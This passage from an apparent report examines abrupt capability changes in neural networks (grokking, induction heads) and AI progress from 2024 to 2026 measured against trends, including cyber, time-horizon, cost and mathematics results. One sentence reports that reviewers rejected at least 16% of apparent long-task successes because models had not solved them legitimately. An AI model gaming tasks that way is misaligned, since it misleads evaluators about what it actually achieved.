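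Cui and colleagues also compared the attention layer with a simpler model that could use only position. In their main example, the simpler model did better until the attention layer switched to the new mechanism. In every setting they tried, the attention layer overtook the simpler model only at or beyond that point.

This derivation clearly shows a change in mechanism, but only for the best solution, which training may not find. To reach the semantic solution in their experiments, the researchers had to start the layer at the teacher's weights. From random starting weights, training sometimes reached one of the two solutions and sometimes got stuck in a solution other than these two.

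### Grokking

Researchers have watched one change of mechanism during ordinary training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. One task was division with numbers that wrap round at 97. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible questions.

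Within 1,000 steps, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly. On the other half of the questions, which were kept out of training, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The team named this delayed success grokking.

The example is less abrupt than it looks in its well-known chart. The time axis is logarithmic, so the rise between 100,000 and a million steps appears as a leap near the end. On a linear axis it could take up most of the chart. Power and colleagues also chose the settings to show how late learning can begin. They left out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and usually helps such networks generalise.

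The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, when the network had only 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the typical wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, scores on old and new questions rise roughly together. For some tables, the network never learned the rule within the time allowed. Even when given 95% of the answers to one complicated formula, it only memorised them.

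### Hidden progress before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out what one such network had learned. Its task was addition with numbers that wrap round at 113. It learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation, as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it computed a score from terms of the form

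cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which are largest when *c* is the right answer. It used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would leave neighbouring answers hard to separate, since with *k* = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. With all five, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

The team tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%, so the circle method was producing the correct answers and the rest of the calculation was making them worse. The account also meets Krakauer and colleagues' requirement for emergence, because five frequencies and some school trigonometry describe the behaviour of more than 200,000 parameters.

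Knowing the final method, the researchers could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Training sums | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorises the answers | Quickly become correct | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | Gradually builds the circle method | Correct | Poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | Loses the memorised answers | Correct | Suddenly become correct |

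The jump in the last row came after the network had built the mechanism. During the middle period, test scores and ordinary loss barely changed. But when the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance on the training sums suffered more as training went on, which showed that the network was increasingly relying on them. Memorised answers interfered with new sums until weight decay removed them.

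In grokking, then, a new mechanism forms gradually, but the test score improves suddenly. Unlike many of the jumps in the dispute over scoring, this improvement also appears in the loss on new sums, which is a continuous measure.

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the hidden measures only after they had analysed the finished network by hand to learn which frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come.

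### Why the wait ends

One explanation of the timing is that memorising needs larger weights than the general method, so weight decay slowly favours the general method. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, decay alone would halve an unneeded weight about every 700 steps, which fits a clean-up lasting a few thousand steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay from this idea. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' weights, so doubling the ratio adds a fixed number of steps.

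The overall size of the weights also explains why grokking is common in some settings and absent in others. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic. A long delay therefore results from the training setup and is not inevitable when networks learn arithmetic.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead attributes grokking to noise in training. Most networks train on a random batch of examples at each step, which makes the updates noisy. On this account, a network is trapped in a poor solution until the noise happens to push it out, as a shock can start supercooled water freezing. The logarithm of the waiting time should be proportional to the batch size, so if a network waits 1,000 steps, doubling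 its batch could make it wait a million. This prediction is easy to test. But noise from random batches can't be the whole explanation, because the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied grokked while training on all their examples at every step.

Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. Zhao would accept the term only if someone identifies a quantity that tracks the mechanism and shows how the change sharpens or stabilises as the data, the network or the training varies. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes a test like this, which varies the size of the system, measures how the network represents the task and tries to rule out a smooth change before identifying the type of transition. The paper also cites work that compares grokking to the slow settling of glass, which hardens without a sharp transition.

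*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law for when generalisation starts, using 384 combinations of training settings. This formula could predict when a similar network will grok even if the dispute over phase transitions continues.

### Induction heads

Language models also change suddenly early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Some of these, called induction heads, continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it, which lets the induction head find the token that followed "Mrs" last time.

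Across dozens of models, induction heads formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models got much better at using earlier text. Before it, they typically gave the right token at most about 16% more probability at the 500th position in a passage than at the 50th. Afterwards they gave it about 50% more, and the advantage stayed there for the rest of training. The change was large enough to produce a visible bump in the loss curve, which averages over all kinds of text. It also made some predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appeared after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model was more confident of the wrong name than it had been before the window.

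Models with one layer did not form induction heads or show the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design to let a single layer combine each token with the previous one, one-layer models showed the improvement too. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, the team had only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of training.

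In small models, one mechanism can also replace another during training. In the controlled network described in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers early on. By the end of training, removing their direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because second-layer induction heads had taken over.

The timing turns out to be surprisingly regular. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that induction heads form after about

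*U* = 570,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

training steps, where *B* is the number of passages in each batch and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. The formula worked for models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and adding the number of parameters did not significantly improve it.

| Passages per batch | Tokens per passage | Steps before induction heads form | Tokens seen by then |
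|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, the change therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens, so neither quantity has a fixed threshold by itself. Aoyama and colleagues also found that no induction heads formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short passages rarely repeat a pair of words. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started, but didn't clearly change when they started.

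*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a minimal task, the waiting time before induction heads form grows with the square of the input's length, while in real text, longer passages made the heads form after fewer training steps. The two results need not conflict, since a longer real passage supplies more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. But the difference shows that it is risky to apply a formula from an artificial task to ordinary text. The paper's more promising finding is that only three dimensions of the model's parameter space accounted for the whole change. This is another very short description of the kind that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

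### Different starts, different rules

Even in a controlled experiment, a network's size and data may not determine what it learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network uses for modular addition to a lottery among its random starting weights, so two networks can use different frequencies and still get the same answers.

Random starts matter more when the possible methods give different answers. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to do addition, using 200 random starts at each size. Some networks learned a general method, while others of the same size failed. The smallest networks to succeed had three layers in one series and two attention heads per layer in another. In a similar counting task, performance leapt suddenly as the networks grew with one random seed, but followed an almost straight line with another.

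The team also taught networks to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The bird that can fly will sing" becomes "Will the bird that can fly sing?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the bird that fly will sing?" The training questions fitted both rules, which gave different results only on the test sentences.

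With three layers, most networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Greater size made individual networks more consistent but did not ensure that they all learned the same rule. In a related experiment, the networks' ordinary training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, so nobody could have detected from the losses that the networks had split into groups.

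### From small networks to large ones

Most of these experiments do not test whether a bigger model becomes different in kind. In the perceptron and the attention model, the sudden change comes with more data, and in grokking and induction heads it comes mainly with longer training. Zhao and colleagues, the main exception, found real minimum model sizes, but these are tiny compared with language models, so they give little reason to expect a new threshold at 100 billion parameters.

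The findings on induction heads transfer best to large language models, because researchers have found these heads in models of widely different sizes and can predict when they will form. Grokking is harder to transfer. Its long delay comes from training repeatedly on a small set of examples until the network has memorised them all. A language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times and cannot memorise trillions of tokens, so it has no comparable period of perfect answers on its training data and poor answers elsewhere. It could still grok a narrow skill for which it had few examples. Berti and colleagues mention methods for monitoring grokking during the main stage of language model training.

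Induction heads affect so much of the text that their formation is visible in the overall loss, and Olsson and colleagues point out that this is unusual. Most other changes would be too small to notice there, and a network with many things to learn may learn them at different times. The theory of noise-driven escape predicts up to one stage of grokking for each separate feature of a task. Thousands of small steps at different times would average out to a smooth curve.

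Nobody knows how much random starting values affect large models, because developers rarely train the same model twice. The evidence from Alibaba's Qwen models comes from resetting one layer of a trained model, which leaves most of its earlier learning in place. Training 200 copies of GPT-3 from scratch would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That was far too many in 2020, but the largest developers now use more than that to train a single leading model.

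## AI progress from 2024 to 2026: jumps measured against trends

Researchers can check a suspected jump by comparing the new model with earlier ones and estimating how much sooner it arrived than the trend predicted. They cannot check it by repeating the training, because developers rarely train a leading model more than once.

### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts, the project that measured the jumps in explosives and ship size, does this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the last record, *x*₀, is *t* years old and records had been rising by *r* a year. A new record *x*₁ is then a jump of

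*J* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*r* − *t* years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record rose by two units a year and then stood at 600 for five years, a new record of 800 adds 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large.

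Choosing *r* means judging how far back the trend goes and whether it is a straight line or an exponential. Because *t* is subtracted, the jump is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's progress arrives at once (AI Impacts, 2019). A jump counts as robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

| | Ten years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
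|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers chose trends they suspected contained jumps, so such jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measurement than in others. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and had only two such jumps in total, both under 100 years. Tests of general AI ability are more like these six. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

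Grace noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in growth. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

### A lead of seven months

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this claim by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, into one index. Scores on the index had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

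The model arrived seven months early, which is 6% of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. The top of the interval is just over one year. But the trend was only about fifteen months old, so seven months was almost half its length. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

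Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was easy to miss at first because an early version had scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and many of the tests first used to compare the two models were too easy to show a large gap. The lead became clear once researchers had harder tests and results for the finished version.

*Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model does not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break. So the model may be ahead of the trend when plotted against time but on it when plotted against size.

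Epoch AI had to rely mainly on counts of discoveries to assess how well AI finds flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models for this work, so the rise could have come from more searching as well as from a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched.

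### Task lengths and the bend around 2024

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. The longest horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but the estimated growth rate depends on the starting date used for the trend.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
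|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, later fit | 129 days | 7.1-fold |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 165 days, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. With the new tasks, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth even higher, at about tenfold a year.

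The trend did steepen. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* dates the change to 2024 and suggests that it came from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past results and seeing which best predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it tried, and it also attributes this to reasoning models. The three were METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale by estimating a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never met.

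The bend began with a model that was only roughly six months ahead of the old trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. On that trend, the horizon should have reached 12 hours about five months earlier, around the beginning of August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

Measurements at the top of the scale are less reliable because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had not solved the task legitimately.

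Ten years of progress is a very demanding standard in such a fast-moving field. The first nuclear weapons multiplied the power of explosives by about 2,250. At one doubling every 196 days, a time horizon grows that much in six years, so a model that increased the horizon by the same factor in one step would still fall short of the ten years required for a moderate jump. To qualify, a successor to Opus 4.6 would have had to handle tasks of about five million hours, or more than two thousand working years. The absence of ten-year jumps is thus partly a result of AI's rapid ordinary progress. However, the recent leads are not dramatic as multiples either, since six months on METR's old trend is a factor of about 1.9.

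### The falling cost

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026).

Estimates for individual tests vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one group that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on a harder one. Another group found falls ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

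A cost that falls 13-fold every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no jump, but it can still change behaviour abruptly. Suppose a job costs $1,000 when an AI system does it and $20 when a person does. After one year the AI system's cost is $77, and employers still have no reason to use it. After two years it is $6, and the AI system is cheaper than the person.

### Open problems in mathematics

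Recent progress in mathematics is the hardest to describe as gradual. In July 2025, several AI models each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, but Olympiad problems have known answers. In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered an Olympiad gold medal a good guide to what AI could do.

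AI had already solved or helped to solve a few open problems by then, and in the summer long-standing ones were resolved in quick succession. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists a 30-year-old conjecture disproved on 23 July and a 153-year-old one on 30 July. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

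On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

To measure the overall change, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

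Thirty-two solutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the record year and about 70 times the earlier average. The size of the jump in years depends on whether the old pace is taken to be the record or the average. At the record pace of four a year, 32 solutions would take eight years, so the jump is seven and a half years, which is below AI Impacts' lowest standard. At the average pace, they would take more than 34 years, which puts the jump well above that standard. Luck cannot explain a difference this large, since even at the record pace one would expect only two solutions in six months.

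AI also did not specialise in finding counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general claim. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The acceleration was much harder to see a few months earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked for changes in the rate at which problems on fixed lists were solved. One was the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, of which mathematicians had solved just under two a year since 2019. In the eight months after Green's last revision, people and AI models settled two more problems and half of another. That is a little over twice the earlier rate, but the numbers are too small to show much.

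The same investigation found no clear speed-up in seven data series tracking improvements to algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year from better software. A general leap in AI's ability to make discoveries should have shown up in some of these series, although companies may have kept their best improvements secret.

### The Riemann hypothesis

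On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For all the zeros that matter, a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that it is always 1/2.

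Mathematicians can measure partial progress towards a proof by how much of the strip they have shown to contain no zeros, even though a proof seems like an all-or-nothing event. Until October they had ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge, which narrows further up the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip was known to be empty. The November proof ruled out zeros everywhere in the strip except on the centre line.

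These results limit the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x*. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error to about *x*^(7/8) and the November result to about *x*^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. For that count, the October result allows an error of around 10²¹, or about 5%, and the November result allows an error of around 10¹², or less than one part in ten billion.

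The partial result itself surprised experts. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said "no one ever imagined" that anyone would prove it without also proving the full hypothesis. Here, a finer measure splits one jump into two, about six weeks apart. Before that, the width of the empty strip had stayed at zero for 167 years. AI Impacts' formula cannot measure the October jump, because it would have to divide by an earlier rate of zero. For the November jump, the earlier rate is a quarter of the strip in 167 years, so clearing the other three-quarters would have taken about 500 years. But that rate is a poor trend to measure against, because it rests entirely on the October result.

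The share of zeros that mathematicians had proved to lie on the centre line gives a more usable trend. It passed one-third in 1974, two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths in 2020, a gain of one-twelfth in 46 years. The proof added the other seven-twelfths, which would have taken 322 years at that pace. Six of those years had passed since 2020, so the jump is 316 years, close to the 351 that AI Impacts found for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

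However, this figure shows little about AI. Few mathematicians expected those gradual gains to lead to a proof. A person who proved the hypothesis in 2100 by another method would also have produced a jump of more than 200 years, because by this measure a complete proof always arrives far ahead of the trend.

### A jump in ability or a common level of difficulty

The burst of solutions could mean that AI's mathematical ability jumped in 2026, or that it rose steadily until it passed the level that many open problems require. The second case would be the fixed-bar effect on a large scale.

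Intercontinental missiles, like the first non-stop transatlantic flight, are an example of how smooth trends can produce a jump. Grace calculates that an unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cover the shortest distance across the Atlantic, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The first rocket able to cross therefore had to be much faster than aircraft, and anyone following the trends for both could have predicted this.

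For mathematics, the explanation works only if many problems are similarly difficult for a machine. Suppose each problem requires a certain time horizon to solve, and these requirements form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the share of problems that a steadily improving model would solve in its best six months. The second column uses METR's doubling time of 129 days. The third uses a pace 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's central estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

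| Range around the middle difficulty that holds two-thirds of the problems | Solved in six months | At 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 4 | 28% | 50% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 17% | 31% |
| Within a factor of 100 | 8% | 16% |
| Within a factor of 1,000 | 6% | 11% |

Solving 32% of the problems in six months is therefore possible without a jump in ability, but only if progress has accelerated and most of the problems are within about a factor of ten of the middle difficulty. That seems a narrow range for famous problems, some of which people have worked on for over a century.

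Problems that differ greatly in difficulty for people may be similarly difficult for a machine. For example, in the collection *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". If many open problems needed a known technique from a distant field, people may have failed to solve them because no one knew both fields. A model that has read about all the techniques could start solving these problems at about the same time, once it can complete a long argument without a mistake.

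The success rates also fit a gradual rise better than a sudden mastery of mathematics. In August, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems on one of Epoch AI's lists, and guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. In October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 9% of them, or 6% counting only full solutions. But it had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so these percentages depend on the choice of problems.

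One of the October figures fits poorly with the idea of a single level of difficulty. The 372 problems include 90 from a list of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as most important in mathematics. OpenAI's success rate on that list was therefore at least 18%, about twice its overall rate. If more important problems were harder, the rate should have been lower. The problems on the list may be more clearly stated, or have more earlier work to build on.

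Effort also exaggerated the change, as it did for software flaws. OpenAI tried thousands of problems and published its successes on a single day. If it had tried the same problems with each of its models since 2024 and published each solution as soon as it was found, the count would have risen earlier and less steeply. Cost is a less likely reason that the solutions didn't come sooner. The ten solutions published in August cost about $200 each, and even if they had cost 13 times as much a year earlier, a university could have afforded $2,600 for a famous theorem.

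The best-supported explanation is that ability grew faster than before and passed the level that many problems require, just as companies began trying problems in bulk. Ability grew about twice as fast as before by METR's estimates, whereas the rate of solutions rose about seventyfold. A smaller jump in mathematical ability itself is still possible, because nobody has published a test of successive models on the same open problems with the same amount of computing.

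The new proofs allow a better test. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model's performance when given part of a worked solution can show progress that its unaided score does not. Researchers could now give models from 2024 and 2025, which were trained on text written before these proofs existed, the first tenth, quarter or half of each proof and ask them to finish it. If each generation needed a little less help than the last, the ability grew gradually. If every model before a certain date failed even with most of the proof, and the next one succeeded without any of it, the ability jumped.
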